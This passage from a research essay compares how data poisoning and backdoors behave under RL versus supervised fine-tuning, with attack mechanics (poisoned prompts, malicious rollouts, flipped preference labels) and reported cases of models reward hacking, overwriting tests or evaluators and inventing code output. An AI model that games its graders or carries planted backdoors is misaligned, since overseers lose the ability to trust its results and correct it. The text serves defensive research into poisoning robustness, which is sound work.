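GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives a rare success more weight. Averaged over many groups of eight, the push on a very rare behaviour is $2.65p$ instead of $p$, so at $p = 0.0001$ the gap from SFT narrows from a factor of 10,000 to about 3,800. With Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, the gap would be over 11,000. A result with one variant may therefore not hold for another when the behaviour is rare.

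The rule that nothing happens until the behaviour occurs has an exception. *Backdoors in RLVR* rewards harmful answers to poisoned prompts and also penalises refusals. If a refusal scores worse than some other harmless answer, training can make refusals less likely before the model has written anything harmful. Some of the probability that refusals lose may go to harmful answers.

### Why identical runs can fail or succeed completely

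A hypothetical run with 200 poisoned prompts, five passes over the data and eight rollouts per prompt samples 8,000 rollouts on poisoned prompts. If the behaviour's probability stays at 0.0001, the expected number of occurrences is 0.8, and the attack fails completely in the 45% of runs that contain none.

In the other runs, the first occurrence gets a large positive advantage, which makes the next one more likely. Suppose it raises the probability tenfold on all the poisoned prompts (also an invented figure). If it comes a tenth of the way through the run, 7,200 rollouts remain, and about seven more occurrences should follow even if the probability rises no further. Each of those raises the probability again. If the first occurrence comes nine-tenths of the way through, only 800 rollouts remain, and the run may end before a second. Results from the same poison and settings will therefore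 tend to cluster near 0% and near 100%, because the timing of the first occurrence is a matter of chance.

Runs split like this only within a fairly narrow range of starting probabilities. At 0.00001, 92% of runs would never contain the behaviour, and the training method would look robust. At 0.001, only about one run in 3,000 would never contain it, and the same method would look vulnerable. The starting probabilities of two models could easily differ by that much.

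Something similar happens with faulty graders. In the earlier experiment where 5 of 10 seeds collapsed, the collapsed models mostly ended up giving empty answers that the judge accepted, and according to Gupta and Joshi they settled into this behavior within about 170 steps. Gupta and Joshi also cover a study in which researchers built eight biases into a judge. Models took between 68 and 478 steps to start exploiting six of them and never exploited the other two. If that study had stopped at step 300, it could have wrongly concluded that models would not exploit a bias that they began exploiting later.

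A quick check of the starting model may not reveal whether a run is in the risky range. Suppose a researcher samples eight answers to each of 200 triggered prompts and never sees the behaviour. By the rule of three, its probability could still be as high as 0.19%, which would mean about 15 occurrences in the invented run. Lowering that upper limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 samples without an occurrence. That is a lot of sampling, but it requires no training and is needed only once per starting model.

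The attack in *Backdoors in RLVR* probably didn't depend on this kind of luck. Llama started at a rate of 9.0% and Mistral at 24.6%, both measured over eight tries, which implies average probabilities of at least 1.2% and 3.5% per answer. If the poisoned prompts had similar rates, the invented run would contain more than 90 occurrences even for Llama.

### What the starting model makes easy to find

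Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, used deliberately flawed graders to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals. A flawed grader has the same effect on training as reward poisoning, even though this experiment had no attacker.

One of the graders accepted any answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the models put it before mostly correct reasoning, and accuracy levelled off lower than in clean training. When it was "python", they wrote code that they couldn't run and made up the output. Gupta and Joshi report accuracies of 85.6% with a clean grader, 64.3% with "Certainly" and 0.6% with "python". Both words earned the same reward, but the models had learned to associate them with different habits in earlier training.

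In further runs with three-token phrases, the result depended on how common the phrase was at the start and on whether answers containing it were more or less accurate than others. Among phrases that went with wrong answers, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones tended to die out even though the grader accepted them. This gives limited support to the idea that rare behaviour is hard to reinforce, because the researchers did only one training run per phrase and chose from phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting model's outputs. Even the "rare" phrases were around 500 times more common than a behaviour with a probability of 0.0001.

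Another grader rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. An SFT experiment would have tested only the workaround that the researcher thought of and wrote into the data.

Exploration also tends to shrink during training. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu et al., 2026) describes a theoretical analysis in which RL first strengthens good tokens that the model already samples often, and reaches better but unlikely tokens only after long exploration. Meanwhile, the outputs become less varied, which is called entropy collapse. A planted behaviour that hasn't appeared early may therefore become even less likely later.

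The advantages in the table add to this when a normal correct answer also earns the reward. Early in training, a poisoned rollout may be the only one in its group to score 1, which gives it a large advantage. Once seven of eight rollouts succeed, the advantage is only +0.38, and when all eight succeed it is zero, so the model has to learn the poisoned behavior while the task is still hard for it.

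Researchers disagree about how far RL can extend a model's abilities beyond those it started with. Some studies surveyed by Hu and colleagues find that RLVR only makes the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve given enough tries. Others find new solutions after RL, especially when SFT has first taught the basic skills. For poisoning, this suggests that SFT could make a behaviour possible and RL could then amplify it.

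The direct evidence for that is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that first fine-tuned six models on solutions, 1.2% of which cheated the grader. Two of the six then learned to cheat within 100 RL steps, compared with two of eight models that weren't fine-tuned this way. Those shares are much too close to show that the fine-tuning made cheating more likely. But real performance collapsed in the two fine-tuned models that learned to cheat, while it only levelled off in the other two that did.

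### One score for every token

GRPO applies a rollout's advantage to every token in it. If a solution to the primes problem reaches 77 and also contains an irrelevant sentence, the sentence gets the same credit as the arithmetic. This usually does little harm because irrelevant sentences also appear in wrong answers, so the positive and negative updates roughly cancel. To reinforce unwanted text, an attacker has to make it appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones.

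Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested this in decentralised GRPO, where several machines share their answers and each trains on the whole pool. One machine in four was malicious and submitted answers that had the right final result but also contained unwanted content. The grader checked only the format and the final result, so it gave these answers full marks.

The honest models were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers averaged results over five seeds. An irrelevant phrase appeared in almost all of their answers after about 40 iterations. The attack success rate was around 90% for a false sum, 2+2=5, and just over 50% for code that imported the attacker's library. Another attack more than doubled the length of answers.

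This is strong evidence that rewarding the final result can also reinforce unwanted text in the same answer. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary RL with poisoned prompts, where the model has to produce the behaviour itself before it can be rewarded, because here the attacker's machine produced it for the honest models. Training on someone else's answer with a positive advantage is close to SFT with a weight on each example, so I expect SFT results to predict this attack better than they predict most RL poisoning.

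One defence that Blagoev and colleagues tried restores the usual limit of RL by rejecting any answer that contains a token outside the receiving model's 50 most likely choices at that point. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the code import, which the models would hardly ever have written themselves. It didn't stop the false sum or the long answers, which the models could plausibly have written.

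Most of the attacks took longer to succeed with 3-billion-parameter models. Blagoev and colleagues attribute this to better honest answers. That fits the table of advantages, where a poisoned success receives a smaller advantage when the rest of the group also succeeds.

### The penalty for drifting

It would be natural to expect the drift penalty in the RL objective, with its weight $\beta$, to block planted behaviour. For a given prompt, the best policy under the penalised objective is

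$$\pi^*(y)\propto \pi_{\text{start}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

If the planted behaviour scores 1 and everything else scores 0, the reward multiplies the odds of the planted behaviour by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$ this factor is about 22,000, which raises a behaviour's probability from 0.01% to 69%. At $\beta=1$ the factor is only 2.7, so the planted behaviour stays very rare, but so does any other rare behaviour that the reward favours, including those the developer wants.

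The formula gives the end point of training but not the time needed to reach it, and GRPO's rescaling of rewards changes the practical effect of a given $\beta$. Still, the experiments are consistent with the formula. Blagoev and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.01 and 0.1 against the irrelevant phrase and found that the penalty gave minimal protection and harmed ordinary learning.

### Forgetting

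SFT tends to damage a model's other abilities more than RL does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, science and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings. Among models that did equally well on the new task, those trained with RL kept more of their performance on unrelated tests.

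To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the science task. Two were on-policy, meaning the model trained on its own fresh outputs, and two used fixed answers from elsewhere. One method of each kind also trained on wrong answers as negative examples. Both on-policy methods caused less forgetting, and the negative examples made little difference. They suggest that many different policies can solve a new task, and that on-policy training tends to reach one close to the starting model.

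SFT doesn't necessarily forget more than RL. On a toy image task, SFT forgot even less than RL when it was trained on correct labels calculated to keep the model as close as possible to its starting behaviour. Forgetting seems to depend more on where the training answers come from than on whether the method is SFT or RL.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern, with SFT forgetting more than RL, in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of up to 8 billion parameters. Their tests of forgetting included two safety benchmarks. The drift penalty wasn't the main reason, since RL usually forgot about as little without it. SFT on answers the model had generated before training still forgot more than RL, but generating new answers at the start of each epoch reduced the forgetting substantially. The pattern doesn't always hold, since the paper also gives a simplified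 mathematical case, with a single-peaked policy, in which SFT forgets slightly less than RL.

SFT can cause forgetting even when every training answer is correct. Liang and colleagues prove this for their simple model, in which SFT also learns the teacher's preferred wording, and that can move the boundary between right and wrong answers on an earlier task. Their proof ignores sampling noise and assumes the starting model has no wording preferences, so it shows that this can happen but not how large the effect is in a language model.

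Forgetting matters for poisoning experiments in two ways. First, SFT can weaken refusals even on unpoisoned data, so without a clean-trained baseline, the ASR after SFT mixes the poison's effect with ordinary forgetting. Second, if RL preserves earlier learning better than SFT does, it may also preserve a backdoor planted before RL begins. This is more likely when the trigger never appears in the RL prompts, because then the reward never penalises the behaviour. The second point is a guess from the mechanism, since none of these three forgetting studies tested a backdoor.

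Less forgetting also does not protect behaviour that a corrupted reward directly targets. A model may keep its general knowledge through RL and still learn not to refuse if refusing lowers its reward.

### Predictions for each kind of poison

These mechanisms lead to different predictions depending on what the attacker corrupts and how common the target behaviour is at the start:

| Poison | SFT experiment standing in for RL | Prediction |
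|---|---|---|
| RL prompts that reward a very rare behaviour | Train on answers that show the behaviour | SFT overstates RL's vulnerability |
| Random errors in the scores | Train on the same share of wrong answers | SFT usually overstates it |
| A grader flaw that the model can learn to exploit | Train on a fixed set of answers that the grader accepted | SFT understates it |
| RL prompts or rewards that favour a fairly common behaviour | Train on answers that show the behaviour | Unclear |
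| Flipped preference labels | Train on the answers marked better | Unclear |
| Backdoor planted before a clean RL stage | Continue with clean SFT instead | SFT probably understates the backdoor's survival |

The prediction for very rare behaviour is the most reliable because it follows from the sampling probabilities. It would no longer hold if an earlier SFT stage had already made the behaviour more common, or if the attacker could supply rollouts directly.

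Random errors should do less harm in RL than in SFT, which trains the model to give the wrong answers in its data. In RL, the model can't learn to trigger random reward errors, and over many rollouts they mostly weaken the training signal. This may not hold for every model, since the Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were flipped.

A flaw that the model can exploit is more dangerous in RL than in SFT because training keeps pushing the model toward it. Egashira and colleagues used a grader that accepted near misses, and by about step 50 almost every wrong answer fell within its tolerance. When they halved the tolerance so that it covered errors in only one direction, the grader made fewer mistakes at the start, yet the models ended up worse. An SFT dataset collected at the start would contain few of these wrongly accepted answers and would not reflect how the model learns to produce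 more of them.

When the behaviour is fairly common, SFT still learns it faster per step, but RL may repeat each prompt hundreds of times and gets stronger feedback as the behaviour becomes more frequent. The number of passes over the data could easily determine which method looks more vulnerable.

Flipped labels affect RL only if they change the reward model and the language model then samples answers that the reward model overrates. If it rarely samples such answers, SFT results will overestimate the danger in RL. If the reward model has learned a broad preference, such as one for longer answers, RL can push the language model much further in that direction than any answer in the dataset, and SFT results will underestimate the danger.

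## Checking whether a supervised result predicts an RL result

SFT can stand in for RL if it rarely mispredicts RL results, or if researchers know in advance which direction its errors will take. The LASR Labs study, audited in a later section, is one of the few that have trained on the same poison both ways. Most of the evidence comes from related work on models that had SFT before RL, models that learned to exploit flawed graders, and attacks on preference data.

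### Why researchers use SFT as a proxy

SFT needs far less compute than RL, so the budget for one long RL run can cover SFT on several seeds and model families.

SFT also gives the researcher exact control over the dose. If a dataset has 100 poisoned answers and training passes over it twice, the model trains on 200 poisoned sequences. In RL the researcher can fix the number of poisoned prompts, but the model's sampling determines how often the behaviour appears and earns a reward. Two RL runs with the same number of poisoned prompts can therefore reinforce the behaviour a very different number of times.

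Researchers can also use SFT to decide which RL runs are worth doing. For *Investigating reward hacking*, for example, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems whose graders had 26 kinds of flaw. It then used RL to see whether Qwen 3 models, mostly the 8B and 14B versions, would learn reward hacking, which means exploiting a grader for a high score without doing the task. The models learned it very slowly unless the prompt told them to look for flaws.

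EleutherAI then switched to SFT. It trained four models on 371 examples covering 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13 kinds. When the prompt didn't ask for exploits, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B still used them in about 25% of cases, and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. EleutherAI speculated that this difference also explained Qwen's slow learning in RL, and moved its RL work to GPT-OSS.

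That is a sensible way to choose the next experiment, but it doesn't show that SFT predicts RL. None of the models had been through both kinds of training, and the RL run on GPT-OSS was still to come. Later evidence is mixed. Another team got GPT-OSS 120B to hack readily with RL. However, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces two environments that induce reward hacking in Qwen3-4B, a model that EleutherAI had dropped as not capable enough. In one of them the model can overwrite the tests, which may be easier than most of EleutherAI's exploits. Concluding from the SFT screen that Qwen 3 resists reward hacking would have been wrong for at least that environment.

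### When a high SFT score misleads

In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (ICLR 2026), Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with SFT and then GRPO to test whether a model's accuracy after SFT predicted its accuracy after RL, averaged over seven maths benchmarks. They did not poison the data, and they ran SFT before RL rather than in place of it, so they tested a somewhat easier prediction than the one a poisoning researcher needs.

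In one set of Llama 3 8B models, accuracy after SFT explained only 43% of the variation after RL. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model's SFT score kept rising for up to four passes over the same SFT data, but its result after RL stopped improving after two. SFT raised Qwen3-4B's score substantially, but the model did worse after RL than it would have without SFT. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores fastest but led to worse models after RL than training on a random selection.

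The paper gives counter-examples but no failure rate. Its rank correlations allow a rough estimate of one. A rank correlation of 1 means that the SFT measurement puts the models in exactly the order they have after RL, and 0 means no relation. If the two sets of scores roughly follow a joint bell curve, each correlation implies a share of pairs in the wrong order:

| Measured after SFT | Rank correlation with accuracy after RL | Pairs in the wrong order (estimated) |
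|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one try | 0.69 to 0.78 | 21 to 25% |
| Loss on held-out SFT examples | 0.90 to 0.94 | 11 to 14% |
| Accuracy with 64 tries | 0.92 to 0.98 | 6 to 12% |

So someone choosing between two models by their ordinary SFT scores would pick the wrong one 20% to 25% of the time.

The held-out loss does better because it rises when a model has seen the same examples too often, while ordinary accuracy can keep improving. It only works for models trained on the same SFT dataset. Accuracy with 64 tries, or pass@64, counts a problem as solved if any of 64 sampled answers is right. GRPO needs at least one correct rollout to learn from, so pass@64 shows how many problems RL could make progress on. With $n$ samples of which $c$ are correct, the estimate for one problem is

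$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

A poisoning study can calculate the same quantity for the attacker's behaviour. Suppose two models both have an ASR of 2% (an invented figure). The first always shows the behaviour on 2% of the prompts and never on the rest, while the second has a 2% chance of showing it on every prompt. With 64 tries per prompt, the first model still shows it on 2% of prompts, but the second shows it at least once on about 73%. RL would have far more to reinforce in the second model, even though the ordinary ASRs are equal. Using the quantity this way extrapolates from maths accuracy, so a study that relies on it should check it first.

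Kang and colleagues' correlations have their own limits. They did at least four RL runs for each recipe and reported the best performance, so the correlations concern how well training can go, while a defender would be more interested in the worst run. They also left Qwen3 out of the correlation tables because its results after RL hardly depended on the SFT stage. A measurement that ranks models well can still be poor at predicting how well each one performs after RL. In one experiment with Mistral models, pass@64 had a rank correlation of 0.92 but explained only 57% of the variation among models not used to fit the prediction.

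### Reward hacking learned by SFT and by RL

Studies of reward hacking are a useful comparison because flawed graders act like poisoned ones. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) used SFT to train models on toy conversations in which an assistant exploits the way its work is scored. According to the summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026), the habit spread to new and more realistic tasks, and some of the models, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow bad habit leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated situations.

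Yudelson and Ivanov tried to produce both effects with RL alone. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B on coding environments with many different flaws and didn't tell the models that the flaws existed. Both models learned to hack, and on held-out tests, including one based on *School of Reward Hacks*, they hacked more often than before training. Hacking generalized unevenly, because in unfamiliar environments the models often tried one exploit and gave up. Kimi never found the exploits in one of the training environments, so RL couldn't reinforce them.

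The RL runs produced almost no emergent misalignment in either model. Misalignment rates on a standard set of questions were around 1%, and six behavioural tests showed essentially no change. The same two models did become broadly misaligned after SFT on insecure code, which repeated an earlier experiment by Betley and colleagues. However, the SFT runs used insecure code and the RL runs used reward hacking, so the comparison can't establish that SFT overstates the danger of RL. SFT on the transcripts of the models' own RL runs would have separated the effect of the training data from that of the method.

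Yudelson and Ivanov also warn that their RL may have been too weak and that they may have tried too few seeds and settings. A commenter on the post says that several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment with RL failed and went unpublished. If that's right, the published results make emergent misalignment from RL look more common than it is.

Other RL studies disagree about how consistently reward hacking leads to emergent misalignment. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic reported strong, consistent misalignment after models learned reward hacking in the company's own coding environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with open models. Most of their models learned to hack, but misalignment was inconsistent. On the Frame Colleague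 test, two training seeds of the same Olmo 7B setup had misalignment rates of 65% and 39%.

The replication also happens to test whether SFT results predict RL results. In one setting, Golechha and colleagues first used SFT on about 70,000 synthetic documents that described the exploits, then did RL without mentioning the exploits in the prompt. Before RL, all four models hacked very rarely unless the prompt encouraged it. At that stage, when the prompt described the exploits, SFT had raised the hacking rate of the GPT-OSS models but generally not of the Olmo models. But during RL, both Olmo models learned to hack on both seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did.

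A researcher who used the supervised stage to pick the more vulnerable family would have picked the wrong one. There were only two seeds per model, and the families weren't at the same stage of training, since the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's post-training. Both families also learned to hack when the RL prompts described the exploits. Still, the result shows that an SFT ranking can fail when the difficulty in RL is finding the behaviour.

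SFT on insecure code raised Olmo 32B's average emergent misalignment score by about 4 points. After document training and RL on reward hacking, the same model scored 5.7% on one seed and 6.3% on the other. These numbers aren't directly comparable, because the first is an increase and the others are totals. The totals also include an increase from document training, which is supervised and came before RL.

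In these studies, models that learned to exploit some graders tended to exploit others, under both SFT and RL. Broader misalignment and the ranking of model families didn't carry over reliably from SFT to RL. An SFT poisoning experiment therefore probably predicts the behaviour that the poison directly trains better than it predicts the poison's side effects.

### DPO, PPO and a misleading comparison

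Preference tuning falls between SFT and RL. DPO trains on fixed answers, as SFT does, but also keeps the model near a reference model, usually the one it started from. Training with a reward model adds sampling from the model being trained.

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, planted backdoors by flipping preference labels. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, while PPO-based methods require at least 4%. They didn't run PPO, so this eightfold difference compares their result with one from a separate study by Rando and Tramèr (2024). The DPO paper also gives that study's figure inconsistently, as 3–4% in one place and 4–5% in another.

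The paper's own DPO results explain most of the gap. GPT-4 rated how harmful the answers of poisoned Llama 2 7B models were, on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes over the data, the ratings were:

| Share of pairs poisoned | Pairs chosen at random | Pairs chosen for their influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

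Randomly chosen poison needed a rate of about 4% under DPO too. The selected 0.5%, roughly 212 pairs, matched the effect of a random 4%, so the eightfold difference comes from how the attacker chose the pairs. When rated by a clean reward model, however, the selected pairs did somewhat worse, at 2.46 against 3.02. The effect of random poison also falls as the rate rises from 4% to 5%, which suggests that noise is large compared with some of the differences.

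There may still be a real difference between DPO and PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues mention that Rando and Tramèr also tried selecting pairs, using a different measure, and it didn't help under PPO. A proper test would require training with PPO on the pairs that worked so well against DPO. The DPO selection also assumed that the attacker had a lot of information, since it used a copy of the victim model already trained on the clean data. The most influential pairs differed between models, and Llama 2's had almost no overlap with Mistral's or Gemma's.

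Theory doesn't support a fixed ranking either. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther et al., 2025) derives bounds on how many poisoned pairs an attacker needs to impose a chosen policy. The results suggest that DPO tends to stay closer to the reference model than RL on a learned reward does, and more so the further the attacker's target is from the reference. DPO could therefore be safer against an attacker who wants a drastic change. The analysis assumes that the attacker has full knowledge and can construct any pair the attack needs, so it is better evidence of which method is harder to poison than of how many poisoned pairs an attack would take in practice.

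### From a poisoned reward model to a poisoned language model

Rando and Tramèr attacked through the reward model. They added a trigger to some prompts in the preference data and paired it with harmful answers. After RL, the language model was more likely to give harmful answers when the trigger was present. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe the reward model as the easy part to poison. A corrupted reward model is therefore weak evidence that the final language model will misbehave, because RL may not transfer the behaviour to it.

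In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tracked the effect of poisoned data through both SFT and RL. Their attacker wanted a model to mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, in either a positive or a negative light, without a trigger. They poisoned between 1% and about 5% of the data used for SFT and for the reward model. For RL, they used three rounds of best-of-N training. In each round, the language model wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked one, and the language model then trained on that answer as in SFT.

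The attack succeeded in 18 of 24 combinations of name, sentiment and dataset. It counted as a success if the rate of the wanted mention trended upward and reached at least 10% of prompts. In ten combinations, the final model produced the wanted mention on at least 95% of prompts.

This is the most direct evidence here that a measurement after SFT can predict a poisoned RL result. In every case where the SFT model produced the wanted mention in more than 5.3% of its samples, the attack later succeeded. This is plausible under best-of-32, because if each answer has a 5.3% chance of showing the behaviour, 82% of prompts will have at least one such answer among 32. A reward model that always preferred those answers would raise the ASR from about 5% to about 82% in a single round. An ASR of 5% after SFT can therefore look harmless even when it correctly predicts that the attack will succeed, and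 it is a bad estimate of the ASR after RL.

Attacks also generally needed a reward model that preferred the poisoned answer to the original good one at least 82.8% of the time, though one attack worked at 71.4%. Baumgärtner and colleagues found both thresholds by looking at the same 24 results, all from a single 11-billion-parameter model. Another study should test the thresholds on new data before using them to call anything safe.

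They also rescored the poisoned model's answers with a clean reward model. Poisoned answers rarely scored highest until most of the answers contained the name. So the same ASR after SFT can lead to different results, depending on whether the attacker has also corrupted the reward. Best-of-N is closer to SFT than PPO and GRPO are, because it has no updates that make bad answers less likely, so its thresholds may not apply to PPO or GRPO.

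### How to validate an SFT proxy

To find out whether SFT predicts RL in a given setup, a researcher has to run each poisoned condition (one combination of attack, dose and model) with both methods. Both should start from the same checkpoint, and each needs its own clean-trained baseline. The researcher also has to match three things that are easy to get wrong.

**Poison content.** If the RL attack rewards a behaviour on certain prompts, the SFT version should use those prompts with answers that show the behaviour. Answers sampled from the starting model and accepted by the poisoned grader are closer to what RL would reinforce than answers from another source, which may contain wording the model would never produce. If the starting model never produces an answer that this grader accepts, that suggests SFT will overstate the danger.

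**Exposures.** The hypothetical RL run in the previous section, with 200 poisoned prompts and five passes over the data, sampled 8,000 rollouts on those prompts. SFT with one answer per prompt and the same five passes processes only 1,000 poisoned answers. Many of the rollouts won't show the behaviour, so neither number is the right one to match. Running SFT at both 1,000 and 8,000 exposures is better, as is recording how often the behaviour earned a reward in RL. If both SFT results lead to the same prediction, the choice between the two exposure counts doesn't matter.

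**Clean-task progress.** An RL run may look robust only because it hasn't learned anything, including its ordinary task. The researcher should compare checkpoints with similar accuracy on the clean task, much as Shenfeld and colleagues did when they compared forgetting.

Every condition needs several training seeds under both methods. If an attack works in only some RL runs, it may fail in every one of a handful of runs, making the condition look safe under RL when it isn't. Validating with too few RL runs can therefore make the proxy look better than it is.

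### Comparing the two sets of results

With several doses per attack, the researcher can compare how the ASR rises under each method:

| Invented figures, ASR by number of poisoned samples | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, both attacks | 10% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 92% |
| RL, attack A | 3% | 3% | 10% | 35% | 70% |
| RL, attack B | 3% | 30% | 85% | 95% | 97% |

For attack A, RL needs four times the dose that SFT needs to reach the same attack success rate (ASR). SFT is a usable proxy for RL on this attack if the dose is adjusted by that factor, as long as the factor holds for other models. For attack B, SFT overstates RL's ASR at low doses and understates it at high ones, so no single factor can correct for the difference.

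Comparing rank order is a less demanding test, and it is enough if the aim is to choose which attacks to try in RL. A precise estimate still takes many conditions. With 12, a rank correlation of 0.75 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.9. Mixing very small and very large doses can produce a high correlation even if supervised results predict the order poorly for the cases in between, so the researcher should also check the order of different attacks at the same dose.

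For safety, the most important number is the rate of false reassurance: of the conditions that SFT called safe, how many were vulnerable in RL? This invented example has 30 conditions:

| Invented figures | Vulnerable in RL | Safe in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable in SFT | 14 | 4 |
| Safe in SFT | 2 | 10 |

SFT and RL gave the same result in 24 of 30 conditions (80%). But RL was vulnerable in 2 of the 12 conditions that appeared safe under SFT, a false reassurance rate of 17% (95% interval 2 to 48%). The SFT result is informative, since RL was vulnerable in 53% of all conditions. It is still a poor basis for calling a training method safe, because the true false reassurance rate could be almost half. Even with no failures in 12, the one-sided 95% upper limit would be 22%. These limits also assume that the conditions are independent, but conditions on closely related models are not.

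The four false alarms matter less because they would lead a researcher to spend compute on RL runs that turn out to be safe. If compute is short, the researcher can therefore run RL only on the conditions that looked safe under SFT, or on a random sample of them. This is enough to estimate the rate of false reassurance, but not the rate of false alarms.

The cut-off for calling an SFT result safe should be chosen on different conditions from those used to test it. Kang and colleagues fitted their predictions on half of their models and tested them on the other half. A poisoning study should hold out whole model families or whole kinds of attack, because a different dose of the same attack on the same model is too easy to predict. The validation then covers only the conditions sampled. An SFT proxy that works for poisoned prompts in GRPO is still untested for a corrupted grader. Changes in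 RL settings can matter too. Golechha and colleagues saw less misalignment in runs with a higher drift penalty, a setting that ordinary SFT doesn't have.

### What an unvalidated SFT result can claim

Without such a comparison, an SFT experiment supports claims about SFT. That can be useful in itself, since most developers use SFT at some stage, and an attack that works there is a real risk even if RL would resist it. An invented example of wording that stays within the evidence is:

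> "Adding 100 poisoned examples to 10,000 clean ones raised Llama 3 8B's ASR after SFT from 3% to 60%, averaged over five training seeds. We did not test the attack in RL. The result shows that the model can learn this behaviour from example answers, so the attack is worth testing there."

A negative result needs more care, because readers are likely to take it as reassurance:

> "In five SFT runs, the poison raised the ASR by no more than 2 points. This does not show that RL would withstand poisoned prompts or rewards, because the model could find behaviour that was absent from our examples and RL could reinforce it."

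If a paper tested only supervised fine-tuning, its title and abstract should use that term or "SFT". "Fine-tuning" and "post-training" often include RL, so "fine-tuning is robust to poisoning" claims more than the experiment showed, even if the methods section is accurate. A prediction such as "we expect similar results under RL" needs a reason specific to the attack, for example evidence that the starting model already samples the behaviour often.

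After a validation, the claim can mention RL, but it should include the error rate:

> "Twelve of our 30 conditions appeared safe under SFT. RL was vulnerable in 2 of those 12 (17%, 95% interval 2 to 48%). We therefore use SFT to choose attacks for RL testing, and do not treat a negative SFT result as evidence of robustness."

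## Ruling out a weak attack or a faulty measurement

An RL run on poisoned data can end with a low attack success rate (ASR) because the model is robust to the poison, the attack was weak, the model learned nothing during training, or the test missed the behaviour. Researchers have to rule out the last three explanations before claiming robustness, and most of the checks take less compute than the main experiment.

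### Positive controls

A positive control is a condition in which the researcher knows the attack works. It shows that the experiment could have detected a successful attack. For a study of a defence, the natural control is the same attack on the same model with the defence switched off. If the ASR is also 3% without the defence, an ASR of 3% with it is no evidence for the defence. SleeperNets came close to this on the wheeled robot.

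Studies of undefended RL are harder to control, because the claim is that the attack fails even without a defence. The researcher can repeat a published attack that worked in a similar setup, such as the one in *Backdoors in RLVR*. The researcher can also make the attack easier by raising the dose, or by first using SFT to make the target behaviour more common. If the attack then works, the training pipeline can transmit the poison, and the earlier attack probably failed because the dose was too low or the model produced the behaviour too rarely.

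SFT on the poisoned answers is a weaker control. It shows that the model can learn the behaviour and that the test can detect it, but not that the poisoned prompts reached the RL trainer or that the grader rewarded what the attacker wanted.

The control's effect should also be about as small as the effect the study is meant to rule out. A control with an ASR of 95% shows only that the test can detect an obvious backdoor. If the claim allows a margin of 10 points, the researcher needs a control that raises the ASR by about 10 points. A quicker way to check the scoring alone is to mix known examples of the attacker's behaviour into a clean model's answers at a rate of 10% and see whether the scoring recovers that rate.

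### More than one dose

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) argue in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* that nobody could tell how dangerous poisoning was, because researchers had tested attacks with identical goals under inconsistent and often unrealistic conditions. They found that the results were highly sensitive to the testing setup, and built standard benchmarks so that later studies could compare attacks fairly. They worried mainly about attacks that work only in the conditions their inventors chose. Anyone testing a defence should also worry about this sensitivity, because an attack may fail because of some detail of the setup that has nothing to do with robustness.

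Testing several doses makes this easier to see:

| Invented figures, ASR by number of poisoned prompts | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 5% | 30% | 75% | 92% | 95% |
| Defence on | 3% | 3% | 5% | 32% | 78% |

A study that used only 200 prompts would report that the defence cut the ASR from 75% to 5%. The full table shows that the attacker needs about four times as many prompts to reach the same ASR with the defence in place. That may make the defence useful if poisoned prompts are hard to plant, but not if the attacker can easily add more. The undefended row also serves as the positive control. If its ASR stayed flat even at very high doses, the experiment would most likely be broken.

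The length of training needs the same treatment as the dose. The ASR can level off and then change again, so the usual check of training until it stops changing can mislead. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite their own evaluator. The models' early attempts to cheat failed and they backed off, but they later succeeded, most readily when honest reward was scarce. A run stopped while the models were backing off would have looked safe.

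### Tuning the attack to the defence

Carlini and colleagues' evaluation checklist includes adapting attacks to the defence, using a diverse set of attacks, and showing that the attacks have converged. For adversarial examples, part of this is now routine. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings and automatic convergence checks, on 1,024 validation examples. RL poisoning seems to have no equivalent. An equivalent would take far more compute because every attack needs its own training runs. Four attacks with five seeds each would mean 20 RL runs per defence.

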